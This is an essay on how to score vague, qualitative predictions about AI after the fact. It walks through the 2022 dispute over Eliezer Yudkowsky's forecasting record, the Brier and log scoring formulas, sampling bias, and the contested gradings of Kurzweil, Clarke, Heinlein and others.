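# Scoring vague and qualitative predictions about AI in retrospect

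## The 2022 dispute and why ordinary forecast scoring does not fit

Retrospective scoring means judging how well a person's past statements about the future have held up. It is routine for weather forecasters and users of forecasting websites, who state their forecasts in a form that anyone can check later. It is much harder to score the people who have shaped opinion about artificial intelligence, because they have mostly written essays, argued in debates and posted on social media, and have seldom attached a date or a probability to their predictions. Readers still use these statements to decide whom to believe.

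In May and June 2022, people argued at length about how to score the predictions of one such person, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who, together with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, did most to develop and spread the idea that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. That April he had published an essay, "Death with Dignity", which treated this outcome as close to certain. In May one critic complained that he had no real forecasting record. A month later another reviewed his past statements and judged his record mixed at best. Much of the argument that followed was about what it takes to score a prediction at all, though the participants rarely put it that way.

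### How an ordinary forecast gets its score

Suppose that on 1 March a forecaster gives an 80% probability that a certain gauge will collect at least 10 millimetres of rain before 1 April. The forecast is clear and has a date and a probability. On 1 April someone reads the gauge and decides whether the prediction came true, a step that forecasters call resolution. The score can then be calculated from the probability and the outcome.

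The older of the two standard formulas comes from Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is the squared distance between the probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if enough rain falls and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% every time.

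The log score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a help page of the public forecasting website Metaculus, defines it as the natural logarithm of that probability:

Log score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Higher log scores are better, and 0 is the best possible. The same forecast earns ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 if enough rain falls and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 if it does not. The two formulas diverge near certainty, so the choice between them matters a good deal for anyone who tends to make near-certain predictions. If a forecaster gives 99% to something that then fails to happen, the Brier score is 0.980. At 99.99% it is 0.9998, which is almost the same. The log scores for those two forecasts are −4.6 and −9.2, and a forecast of 100% would score minus infinity.

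Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p, their expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope of this with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest when p = q. This guarantee does not hold if the forecaster never gave a number and somebody else picks one years later.

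Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency with which claims come true. About 80% of the claims to which a well-calibrated person gives 80% should come true. A single forecast cannot show calibration, and even a long record of good calibration does not prove insight. Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. A rival who says 90% before every wet day and 5% before every dry one is slightly miscalibrated, because it always rains after the 90% forecasts and never after the 5% ones, but has a much better average score of about 0.005.

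The debate about AI is full of predictions like "AGI will probably arrive suddenly." AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. There is no standard measure for that, and "suddenly" could mean a week or several years. The prediction also gives no date, so nobody can call it false while AGI has not arrived. "Probably" might mean 55% or 95%. If the claim fails, the first reading earns a Brier score of 0.30 and the second a much worse 0.90. A scorer who wants to use the formulas has to supply all the missing inputs afterward, already knowing how things turned out and whom each choice will favor.

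### Four requirements for a track record

The dispute opened on 20 May 2022 on LessWrong, a web forum Yudkowsky founded. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) compared him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble without saying when, then takes credit every time the market falls. Jotto999, a pseudonymous user with forecasts on more than a thousand Metaculus questions, had been provoked by Yudkowsky's remarks about that site. Metaculus users had moved their estimated arrival date for an early form of general AI several years closer in April and again in May, and Yudkowsky had mocked them for being slow to see what he considered obvious. He had also claimed, in an exchange with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that events had fit his views better than those of the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in a 2008 debate about how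 fast AI would advance.

None of this, on Jotto999's view, amounts to a forecasting track record. A record must satisfy four requirements:

- The forecaster registers the forecasts in advance.
- The wording is so unambiguous that people agree afterwards whether the event happened.
- The forecasts carry probabilities or other numbers, so that others can check calibration.
- There are enough of them to rule out a fluke or cherry-picking.

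Yudkowsky had said he avoided working this way because he thought naming particular years harmed one's thinking, and he feared that his "verbalized probabilities will be stupider than my intuitions". Jotto999 answered that people get better at verbalising probabilities with practice, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found in his research on forecasters, and that nobody can tell whether an intuition is stupid without testing it. Another objection was that AGI is too uncertain for precise forecasts. The reply in the comments was that an uncertain forecaster should state a wider range.

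Yudkowsky defended himself in the same thread. In April he had asked, rhetorically, what Metaculus would forecast its own forecast to be in three years. He now said that this question implicitly predicted a further shift, and he claimed a successful advance prediction because the shift had come within a month. Another user, Eli Tyre, pointed out that if the estimate had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, or, more probably, everyone would have forgotten the remark. A third user, artifex, added that the prediction was too easy to earn much credit, because the estimate moves so much that most Metaculus users would have expected it to shorten by five years at some point in three years. Later figures support this. The community's estimate for general AI was June 2036 in July 2022, moved to July 2043 by September, and later returned to March 2038.

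The exchange shows why pre-registration is useful, but the four requirements also have a drawback. In the thread, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which grew out of Yudkowsky's early efforts, shared and endorsed a list of points from Elizabeth van Nostrand. She conceded that precise forecasting is much harder to fake than other kinds of prediction, but said it works only for a small subset of problems, which often excludes the most important ones. Bensinger guessed elsewhere that a hundred forecasts about narrow AI benchmarks would supply perhaps 1% to 10% of the evidence one should use in judging a person's reasoning about AGI. Jotto999 would put the share far higher. Still, almost nobody who shaped the AI debate before 2022 could meet all four requirements, so counting only predictions that meet them would leave nearly everyone without a record,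 including the people who were badly wrong.

Bets partly avoid this problem, and Jotto999 gave Yudkowsky credit for making some. One was with Christiano, on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% and Christiano at 8%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which gives Brier scores of 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano. Yudkowsky's score is better, but both are poor and one event is very little evidence. Before the result was known, Christiano wrote in a comment under Jotto999's post that he expected it to be mostly noise and would have liked to find more disagreements about central topics.

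### Garfinkel's six examples

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, took the opposite approach a month later. On 19 June 2022 he published Garfinkel (2022), *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. He worried about newcomers who accepted on trust that doom was nearly certain. He argued that they should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. He gave six examples in support, which he called cherry-picked, and sorted them by how firmly he thought one could call them mistakes.

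Two he called "fairly clearcut":

1. Until at least 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, by 2010 at the latest. He thought it would lead to human extinction by default unless superintelligent AI came first.
2. In 2001 he apparently believed that his own small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel added the team's high hopes for Flare, a programming language intended for the job.

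Three were "somewhat disputable":

3. In the 2008 debate with Hanson he held that a few people with a deep insight and little computing power could build an AI that rewrites itself and soon overtakes the world. Garfinkel thought that the central role of data and computing power in later AI progress told heavily against this.
4. By the early 2010s he treated the arguments for AI risk as close to decisive, and by his own recollection put the chance of doom at around 50%. Garfinkel thought the arguments still had important gaps.
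5. In the mid-2010s he leaned on "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem about rational choice and conclude that advanced AI will behave as if it were maximising some goal. Later critics, Garfinkel among them, concluded that the theorem implies little or nothing about how real systems will behave.

The last was "somewhat meta":

6. Yudkowsky had not, as far as Garfinkel knew, publicly taken these misses into account.

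The items on this list are more varied than a set of rain forecasts. Only the first two include a date, and neither includes a probability. The third describes how something will happen but gives no date. The fourth and fifth are complaints about the strength of an argument, and they could be fair even if AI does end in catastrophe, because a person can be right for bad reasons. The sixth is about Yudkowsky's conduct and is not a prediction.

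Even the second example, which looks easiest, is hard to score with the formulas. The prediction clearly failed, since its range of years ended in 2020 and no such AI existed, but no document shows how confident Yudkowsky was. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, noted in reply that the original passage contains the words "only a guess", and said that the range sounded to him more like a 70% interval than a 90% one. The miss has a Brier score of 0.49 at 70% and 0.81 at 90%.

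The third example is difficult for a different reason. Two informed people read the same events in opposite ways. In the LessWrong thread, Christiano thought that Hanson had been unusually bad on some questions and Yudkowsky unusually good, but that a small team taking over the world looked even less likely than in 2008, since AI projects now cost billions. Habryka disagreed, recalling that OpenAI had employed some 30 people when it released its language model GPT-2. Ten months later, another user counted about 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, though he still expected small groups to stay close behind the leaders. The exchange was useful and shifted Habryka's opinion, but nobody could have turned it into a numerical score.

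### The replies and what Garfinkel conceded

Four replies to Garfinkel's post shaped the rest of the discussion. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, rejected the method because people who break new ground will always have a mixed track record. Rohin Shah, also a safety researcher, defended using stated beliefs as evidence, as long as one looks at how reasonable they were given what others thought at the time and does not literally compute a Brier score. Bensinger welcomed public discussion of track records but objected that Garfinkel had listed disputed claims as if everyone agreed they were errors. Habryka was the harshest, writing that half of the examples came from a period whose opinions Yudkowsky had disowned and that most of the rest seemed correct to him.

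Garfinkel then posted long reflections in the comments. He conceded that he had not sufficiently supported his main claim, about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky, and that he should have either defended it properly or dropped it. He also regretted not explaining how he chose the examples. He narrowed his claim about sudden AI progress, arguing only that it was unreasonable to be very confident in sudden progress in the early or mid-2000s, when the arguments had obvious holes, whatever one thinks of them now. He said he might remove the coherence example because Shah and Habryka had shown him a more favourable way to read it.

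He stood by the general charge that the record suggests a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. He refused to treat the nanotechnology forecast as a youthful mistake, since Yudkowsky had devoted years of his working life to it. He also still thought that people should discuss the records of influential intellectuals in public. He added that being early to an idea, or doing a lot of good by spreading it, does not make someone a reliable judge of it.

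These concessions seem about right, except that Garfinkel kept the example on early risk arguments. Of the three disputable examples, it depends most on the reader already agreeing with him. He had admitted in the post that a reader who finds his criticisms unfair should disregard it. Since the example counts only for readers who already accept the conclusion, it can illustrate a record but can hardly help to establish one.

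### Two meanings of "track record"

Bensinger also had a broader objection, that Jotto999 seemed to accept qualitative evidence against Yudkowsky but not in his favour. Yudkowsky had credited himself, Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind and Dario Amodei of its rival Anthropic with good calls about AI, such as Hassabis's prediction that deep learning would master the board game Go. Jotto999 had replied that such calls are not a track record, because only properly scored forecasts count. But when Garfinkel criticised Yudkowsky's record on equally qualitative evidence, Jotto999 shared the post approvingly. Bensinger also thought this narrow meaning of "track record" was odd, because it would exclude both Linus Pauling's achievements in chemistry and his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C from Pauling's track record.

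Jotto999 replied that Garfinkel's post was not a forecasting track record either. Jotto999 argued that if someone without scored forecasts keeps suggesting that they anticipate events well, others may fairly point to their statements that look wrong, even if nobody can score them, since otherwise no one could question a pundit. Jotto999 also acknowledged that the evidence comes in degrees, with bets falling between loose remarks and scored forecasts.

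This reply is enough to challenge a claim to exceptional foresight, since a few clear failures cast doubt on such a claim even if the critic has not counted the successes. It does not support an overall judgement, whether "poor" or "mixed", because that requires counting qualitative hits on the same terms as qualitative misses. The simplest fix is to distinguish a scored forecasting record, which is what Jotto999's four requirements describe, from a prediction record, which is the set of a person's past statements about the future that a scorer decides to count. Yudkowsky barely had a scored forecasting record, but his prediction record is very large.

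### Where the scoring differed

Scoring a prediction record in this wider sense requires choices that a date, a number and a defined measure would otherwise have settled. The participants in the 2022 dispute made these choices differently, mostly without saying so.

- Garfinkel counted arguments and habits of self-correction along with forecasts, and picked items that looked bad. Habryka wanted a selection that would treat any other leading figure in the same way.
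- They read the same words differently. Shah thought that Yudkowsky's 2016 talk on coherence invited an argument he had refuted, but that it might also be a compressed version of one he found more plausible.
- Some participants wanted to infer a probability from a confident tone. Ngo objected that tone misleads, because some people voice their own private view and others a view already adjusted toward everyone else's.
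- Garfinkel faulted the claims in the Hanson debate largely for their weak justification at the time. Bensinger replied that simpler considerations had been enough for high confidence in a sudden takeoff: how powerful general intelligence has proved in history, and how badly human thinking often works.
- The standard of comparison shifted between Hanson, the users of Metaculus, and the many people who in 1999 did not take AGI seriously at all.
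- In 1999 Yudkowsky had named 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that surpasses humans. One commenter under Garfinkel's post listed this as a plain miss, and another called it a good prediction, since nearly everybody else had been further off.
- A prophet of extinction can never collect on a correct forecast. One commenter there doubted for this reason that survival should count against Yudkowsky, and then changed his mind when another compared him to a man who keeps insisting there is a bomb in the room.
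- Habryka gave almost no weight to opinions from around the age of twenty. Garfinkel gave them a good deal, because the nanotechnology forecast so closely resembles the later one about AI.
- Garfinkel wanted to know whose probabilities to trust. Ngo wanted to know whose ideas to take seriously, and for that purpose he thought exact probabilities mattered much less.

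## Which statements count as the record

Yudkowsky had been writing about future technology for more than twenty years when Garfinkel criticised his record with six examples. Nobody could grade everything written by someone with such a long public career, so any verdict rests on a sample. How much the sample can show depends on how the scorer chose it.

### How Garfinkel found his examples

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel warned that a fuller survey "would surely give a more positive impression", but hoped that his biased sample was enough to show a mixed record. He explained where the examples came from only later, in the comments. A few years earlier, he had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions to learn the history of the AI risk community. He came away thinking that a dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's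 work at each stage of his career, and that these beliefs had either turned out wrong or come to look overconfident. But he kept encountering the view that Yudkowsky's record was exceptionally good. After "Death with Dignity" appeared, he wrote down the first examples that came to mind.

He had planned to present the examples as the main belief behind each stage. He dropped that plan because he could not show that they were, and he suspected that more thought would turn up favourable examples too. He did not want to spend the time on a thorough accounting, so he called the examples he had "cherry-picked" and added caveats.

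In a footnote he wrote that cherry-picking is normally bad even when the writer admits to it, but that he hoped it was fair against someone whom readers already respect highly and who often draws attention to his own successes. Hearing about some misses does make the sample less biased for readers who have heard only about the hits. But the combined sample still isn't fair, because if an admirer collects five hits and a critic collects five misses, the record will be 50% right for almost anyone who has made enough predictions.

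Habryka objected that he could write a more damaging post of this kind about any other central figure in effective altruism. Garfinkel agreed that this was worth thinking about, but he answered it only for the nanotechnology forecast, pointing again to the years of work Yudkowsky had built on that forecast.

### What a search for misses can prove

Suppose two forecasters have each made a thousand predictions, and one is right 70% of the time and the other 40%. The stronger forecaster has about 300 misses and the weaker about 600. A critic looking for five misses will find them in either record, so a list of five misses barely helps a reader tell which forecaster made them.

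Now suppose the critic draws five predictions at random and all five turn out to be misses. The chance of this is:

Weaker forecaster: 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078

Stronger forecaster: 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

The ratio is 32 to 1 in favour of the weaker forecaster, so a reader who began by thinking the two equally likely should be 97% sure that the predictions came from the weaker one. In a random draw, each miss doubles the odds (0.6/0.3) and each hit multiplies them by 4/7 (0.4/0.7).

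A search for misses is much more informative if the critic reports how many predictions they read. Suppose the critic reads the predictions in random order and stops at the fifth miss. If that takes eight predictions, three were hits, and the odds are about 6 to 1 in favor of the weaker forecaster. If it takes seventeen, twelve were hits, and the odds are about 26 to 1 in favor of the stronger one. Without the number of predictions read, the reader could see the same list of five misses in both cases.

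One commenter under Garfinkel's post asked for this kind of information, using the example of an investigator who sets out to list every bad thing done by Alice, whom everyone considers extremely moral. The list might even improve a reader's opinion of Alice, if the reader had expected worse. To learn anything from it, the reader would need to know how hard the investigator had looked, how many bad deeds to expect given Alice's reputation, and how much good she had done. Another commenter thought it telling that Garfinkel had gone back fifteen years for good examples. Someone replied that this depended on whether Yudkowsky had made many checkable predictions since. Garfinkel himself explained that old claims about transformative technology have had time to fail clearly, while recent ones have not.

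The length of the record also matters. If each forecaster has made only ten predictions, the weaker one has an 83% chance of at least five misses and the stronger one a 15% chance. Finding five misses, even through a deliberate search, is then more than 5 to 1 evidence that the forecaster is the weaker one. Garfinkel's original plan was therefore better than the one he carried out. Few people stake years of work on more than a handful of beliefs, and a critic who lists all of them has no sampling problem. But Garfinkel would have had to show that his list was complete. One commenter objected that only the two clear misses provided much evidence, and that both came from the same early stage of Yudkowsky's career.

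Habryka's objection also suggests a test in which a critic could spend the same number of hours on the writings of several other researchers and compare the results. Garfinkel did not make this comparison.

### People who make few bold claims

Even an equal search can mislead, because some people make far more bold claims than others, and counting misses favours those who make few. Ngo called a mixed track record "the price of entry" to a new field, and argued that if a critic couldn't write a similar post about another researcher, it was almost entirely because that researcher had never made any big claims.

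It also favours people who choose their questions well. By his own count, the economist Bryan Caplan had won 23 out of 23 public bets, mostly by waiting for others to say something rash and then betting against them. This takes good judgement, but Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger who has graded many old predictions, observed that someone who works this way will never predict a big change until it is already very likely.

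Weather forecasters met the problem in the nineteenth century. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Rare and severe event forecast verification*, discuss the tornado predictions that the American meteorologist J. P. Finley made between March and May 1884:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley predicted a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley predicted none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

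Finley was right 2,708 times, or 96.6% of the time. Someone who had said "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. A scorer who counted only tornado predictions would give Finley 28% and find no errors by this rival. Yet the rival's forecasts would have given people no new information, while Finley's warnings were useful because tornadoes occurred in 28% of the cases where he predicted one, compared with just 1.8% of all cases.

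So Ngo is right that a forecaster with a long list of misses, or even a low hit rate on bold claims, can still have real skill, but that doesn't mean a scorer can ignore bold misses. Finley's warnings deserve credit because his full table, including false alarms, is available and because anyone can work out how often tornadoes happen. To credit a writer on AI in the same way, a scorer would need all of the writer's bold claims and some idea of how often such claims come true.

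Garfinkel held that being early to an idea does not make someone a reliable judge of it. He imagined a person who in 2020 gave a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their estimates, but these stayed much closer to zero than to 50%. That person may have seen something valuable that others missed and still have been badly overconfident.

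A record of statements also omits what forecasters failed to predict. One commenter on *Futurism's Track Record*, a LessWrong post about the accuracy of past technology forecasts, thought futurists' failure to foresee home computers, the web or the fall of the Soviet Union was much worse than making some predictions that fell short. Another answered that Murray Leinster's 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe" had described networked home computers and something like a search engine. The next reply was that pulp magazines printed so much science fiction that a reader could find a story to fit almost any later invention.

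### Choosing forecasters by their hits

With enough forecasters, somebody will have predicted almost any surprise, and that person then becomes famous for it. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They derived this from a formal model of forecasting, then checked it against two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the survey data were three years of quarterly forecasts for interest rates and inflation.

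Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who consider all the available information seldom predict them. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to a single signal predict them often, and so get more of them right. Suppose, for example, that inflation jumps in 5 quarters out of 100. A warning sign appears before four of the five jumps, but also in 19 of the other 95 quarters. A forecaster who predicts a jump whenever the sign appears makes 23 predictions and gets four right. With 19 false alarms and one missed jump, this forecaster is wrong in 20 quarters. A second forecaster, who realises that most of the signs are false, never predicts a jump and is wrong in only five. If only correctly predicted jumps count, the first forecaster scores four and the second scores zero, so the less accurate forecaster looks better.

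The real data fit this pattern. In *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, an interview with *Harvard Business Review*, Denrell (2013) said that the analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme events (six) had the worst record overall. His forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, was the most accurate in the survey's last period, when he forecast high inflation against the consensus. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

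The analyst with six hits is only one person. The survey also asked everyone the same questions every quarter, which nobody has done for people who write about AI. Denrell limited his claim to fields where luck matters a lot. He said that a sprinter's Olympic win is not a fluke, but a trader's fortune may well be. Nobody has shown that long-range forecasting about AI is closer to sprinting than to trading, so for now one or two famous hits are poor grounds for choosing whom to trust.

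Choosing people by their famous misses is no better. Denrell mentioned people who had judged Elvis Presley or the Beatles unlikely to succeed. Their predictions were probably sensible at the time, and others went back to them only because the musicians became stars. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) argues more generally that a test restricted to extreme events that happened can discredit even the most skilful forecaster. If only catastrophes that happened count, a forecaster can do well by always predicting one. Scorers can avoid this problem by choosing statements without regard to what happened afterwards.

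### One claim or several

The scorer must also decide how much text counts as one prediction. Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports on old predictions by three science-fiction writers, which the consultancy Arb Research collected and graded for him. In 1960, one of these writers, Arthur C. Clarke, imagined that huge factories might soon use fusion power to extract water, salt, magnesium, bromine, strontium, rubidium and copper from the sea. Arb graded this as one incorrect prediction in a small group of difficult, dated predictions about technology. Clarke got six in that group right and five wrong, or 55%.

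A stricter scorer could count a separate miss for each of the seven substances, since no fusion plant extracts any of them, and Clarke's rate would fall to 35%. A more lenient scorer could count the fusion plants as one miss, credit Clarke with the four substances that industry does take from seawater (water, salt, magnesium and bromine) and mark the other three wrong, which gives 56%. Leaving out whole categories of claim also changes the rate. Isaac Asimov, another of the three, was right in 44% of all his graded predictions and in 73% of those about what technology could do.

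A reasonable rule is to score a claim separately if the author would have made it on its own, and to score claims together if the point lies in the combination. Always scoring a paragraph as a whole penalizes forecasters for giving details. Five independent claims that are each 80% likely will all come true only 33% of the time, while a rival who says only that AI will be important can easily be scored as correct. Always splitting paragraphs lets a forecaster pad a wild scenario with safe remarks. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky's claim that AI could improve very fast can be scored alone, but his picture of a small team whose AI rewrites itself and soon overtakes the world should be scored as a whole because it is a claim about several things happening together.

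Splitting also makes the evidence look stronger than it is when several misses share one cause. Garfinkel's second example combined the forecast that Yudkowsky's team would build a transhuman AI with the programming language Flare and two technical papers on how to design such an AI. He counted these as one item, though a harsher critic could have listed four. The 32-to-1 calculation assumes the five misses are independent. If all five follow from one mistaken belief, they count for little more than a single miss, which gives odds of 2 to 1.

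### Ways to draw a fairer sample

One remedy is to let somebody else choose the people. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and dropped those with no predictions that could be found or graded. Everyone left whose predictions were specific enough to grade did badly. To compare their methods with those of people who had done well, Luu added Caplan, the programmer Steve Yegge, and Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives of the 1990s from memory. Luu admitted that this could introduce bias. That is less of a concern for Yegge, because he stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him, and those later predictions cannot have influenced the choice. The Microsoft memos are more doubtful because they became public through the antitrust case against the company. That case was largely about Microsoft's response to the web browser, so the memos may overrepresent the occasions when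 executives saw the browser's importance coming.

Wikipedia's list has its own bias, since people tend to become famous as futurists by saying exciting things. Karnofsky tried to avoid this by choosing people famous for something else. He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked how good past thinkers were at prediction and warned against looking only at those who became famous for being right. Karnofsky remembered the phrase "Big Three" of science fiction, searched for it and took the names that came up: Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb then graded only their nonfiction. Karnofsky had glanced at a few articles about their predictions beforehand to check whether they were relevant, but he says he did not try other writers and discard them. A scorer of AI forecasters could similarly take everyone who spoke at a particular conference in a particular year.

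After choosing whose predictions to score, the scorer can search everything those people wrote. Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three authors' nonfiction, and extracted predictions by pattern-matching and by hand. Language models can now speed up this work. The sample was not random, because Arb used whatever it could get in digital form, and pattern-matching finds some kinds of sentence more easily than others. But Arb did not choose passages because they looked good or bad. For a book by the physicist Michio Kaku, Luu used a rule that took less work and graded every prediction from the first page to somewhere in the middle.

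If the full list is too long to grade, a random sample is enough. Fifty independent predictions give a hit rate with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which will usually distinguish a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 40% of the time. With twenty predictions, the margin is about 22 points. But most of the sample will be passing remarks, and it may not include the belief that shaped the person's career. It seems best to grade every claim on which the person founded an organisation or wrote a book, and to grade a random sample of the rest separately.

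Publishing the whole list lets others check the work. Arb put its gradings online, offered $5 for each table cell it changed because of a reader's correction, and promised to log even the criticisms it rejected. Garfinkel also acknowledged possible errors, putting the chance that he would later want to correct something in his post at around 50%, but his readers could check only the six examples he had chosen. Arb's readers could also look for hits graded too generously or predictions counted twice. They had less reason to look for predictions Arb had overlooked, because the reward was for changing cells, not adding rows.

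## Charitable and literal readings of the same words

Some of Arb's readers accepted its facts but disputed what the old predictions meant. A charitable reading takes a vague statement in the sense that fits the forecaster best, and a literal reading takes it exactly as worded. Switching between them can change whether a prediction counts as a hit or a miss. The literal reading is sometimes the more lenient one, because the exact wording can commit a forecaster to very little.

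### Five sources of ambiguity

Words such as "routinely" and "commonly" leave the threshold open, and even "most" is unclear unless the writer specifies most of what. Karnofsky once wrote that arguments for expecting advanced AI only after 2100 seemed "reasonably close to nonexistent". Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, replied in March 2022 that he had given several. In *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, Karnofsky stood by his words, saying that Barnett had given reasons why AI might take longer, but not a forecast that weighed everything and put the median after 2100. He added that he might stand by the phrase even if somebody produced such a forecast.

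Scope is often just as unclear. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in the late 1990s that intelligent unmanned aircraft would dominate warfare by 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he called this true of Afghanistan and the American campaign in Pakistan. Someone who took "warfare" to mean war in general would want evidence from many more countries.

A figurative remark about AI becomes hard to score when the thing it used as a comparison actually happens. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, recalls a remark from 2010 that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", to which Yudkowsky replied "Well said." Read literally, the remark looks wrong, since language models now handle English very well and do not control the Earth. If it is instead read as a quip about how much thought real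 understanding takes, it is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that the models do not truly understand.

A vivid scenario may not be its author's central estimate. Writers on AI risk often described an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as it can and wrecks the world doing so. Some may have expected something like this, while others used the story only to show how a badly chosen goal could go wrong.

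A forecaster may mean either that a technology will work or that people will use it. Kurzweil predicted that translating telephones would be in common use by 2009. He had been demonstrating a prototype since 2008, and the first commercial apps reached phones in the second half of 2009. He defended the prediction by pointing out that "commonly used" does not mean ubiquitous, though he conceded that people could argue about how common the technology was.

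### Kurzweil's 86% and 7%

Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct" (likely to come true within a year or a couple of years), 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 127 of the 147, or 86%. In Fortune (2017), he described all 86% as "correct" and gave self-driving cars by 2009 as his example of a miss. Luu graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia and found 4 out of 59 correct, or 7%. Including some borderline items Luu left out would raise this to 7 out of 62, or 11%.

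The two figures come from different sets of predictions. Luu chose the Wikipedia list because Peter Diamandis, who founded a training organisation with Kurzweil, had cited it in an article that repeated the 86% figure. The list has more than 60 entries, and about 40 of them are predictions for 2019, which had not yet come due when Kurzweil graded himself. Only about 15 are for 2009, and Luu gave a definite grade to about a dozen of those. If Kurzweil had marked all of that dozen wrong, his own rate would still have been at least 78%.

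Wikipedia's list also paraphrases the predictions. In the book, computers of 2009 routinely have cameras and "reliably identify their owners from their faces", which the list reduces to being able to recognise a face. Kurzweil's 147 predictions include some very safe ones, such as that portable computers would become much lighter and thinner within ten years. His own total also varied. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives another self-assessment of the same book, in which he rated 89 of 108 predictions entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% combined.

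The few shared items do show how the grading rules differed:

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil's grade | Luu's grade |
|---|---|---|
| "Cables are disappearing" | Correct, because wireless links were spreading and he had not written that cables would be gone | Wrong, because cables had not come close to disappearing even by 2022 |
| People use computer displays built into eyeglasses | Correct, because some soldiers and consumers used them | Wrong, because pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999, so limited use proves nothing |
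| Computers come in the sizes of rings, pins, credit cards and books | Essentially correct, because many small devices with screens existed | Wrong, because only the book-sized ones existed and the sentence has "and" |

Kurzweil graded the cable prediction on the direction of change, while Luu graded it on the end state. They disagreed about eyeglasses because they differed on how many users a technology needs for the prediction to count as correct. The last row depends on whether one missing part makes the whole prediction wrong. Predictions with a clear threshold left less to dispute. Kurzweil had predicted that people would create the majority of text by speech recognition, and he gave himself only "partially correct" because they did not.

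Both graders judged some predictions by their exact wording and others by their general sense. Kurzweil insisted on the exact wording for cables and eyeglasses, where it helped him, but he counted devices that people carried in their pockets as computers "embedded in clothing and jewelry". Luu meant to grade predictions as written, and so accepted that people could give a computer spoken commands by 2009, although this fell well short of what Kurzweil had imagined. Yet Luu rejected the prediction that by 2019 computers would make their own art and music in every field, conceding that it might be technically true but finding it "not even close in spirit".

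The effect of the reading is easier to isolate for Yegge, the programmer whom Luu added to the comparison. Luu graded nine of Yegge's predictions from 2004 in two ways. They scored 4.5 out of 9 (50%) when taken as written, and between 7 and 8 (78% to 89%) with credit for getting the direction right. The statements and the grader were the same, so the difference of 28 to 39 percentage points came from the reading alone. A reader on LessWrong found a similar gap after regrading a sample of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. This reader gave him 10% to 20%, where the original grader had given more than 50%, and thought the main reason for the gap was the requirement that every part of a prediction be right.

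### Two disputed gradings of Heinlein

In 1949 Heinlein wrote: "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb marked this prediction wrong. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the first satellite went up eight years later and people soon followed, so the prediction was true as written.

The commenter, who owned a copy of the essay, then noted that the sentence comes in the middle of a discussion of hospitals for old people on the Moon. The commenter admitted that this considerably strengthened Arb's reading, though Heinlein could still have claimed that he literally meant any space travel. The person who collected the data for Arb stood by the grade and quoted the surrounding passage, in which a husband tells his wife that when she is old and frail she will go to the Moon "and like it". On this view, Heinlein must have meant travel for ordinary people.

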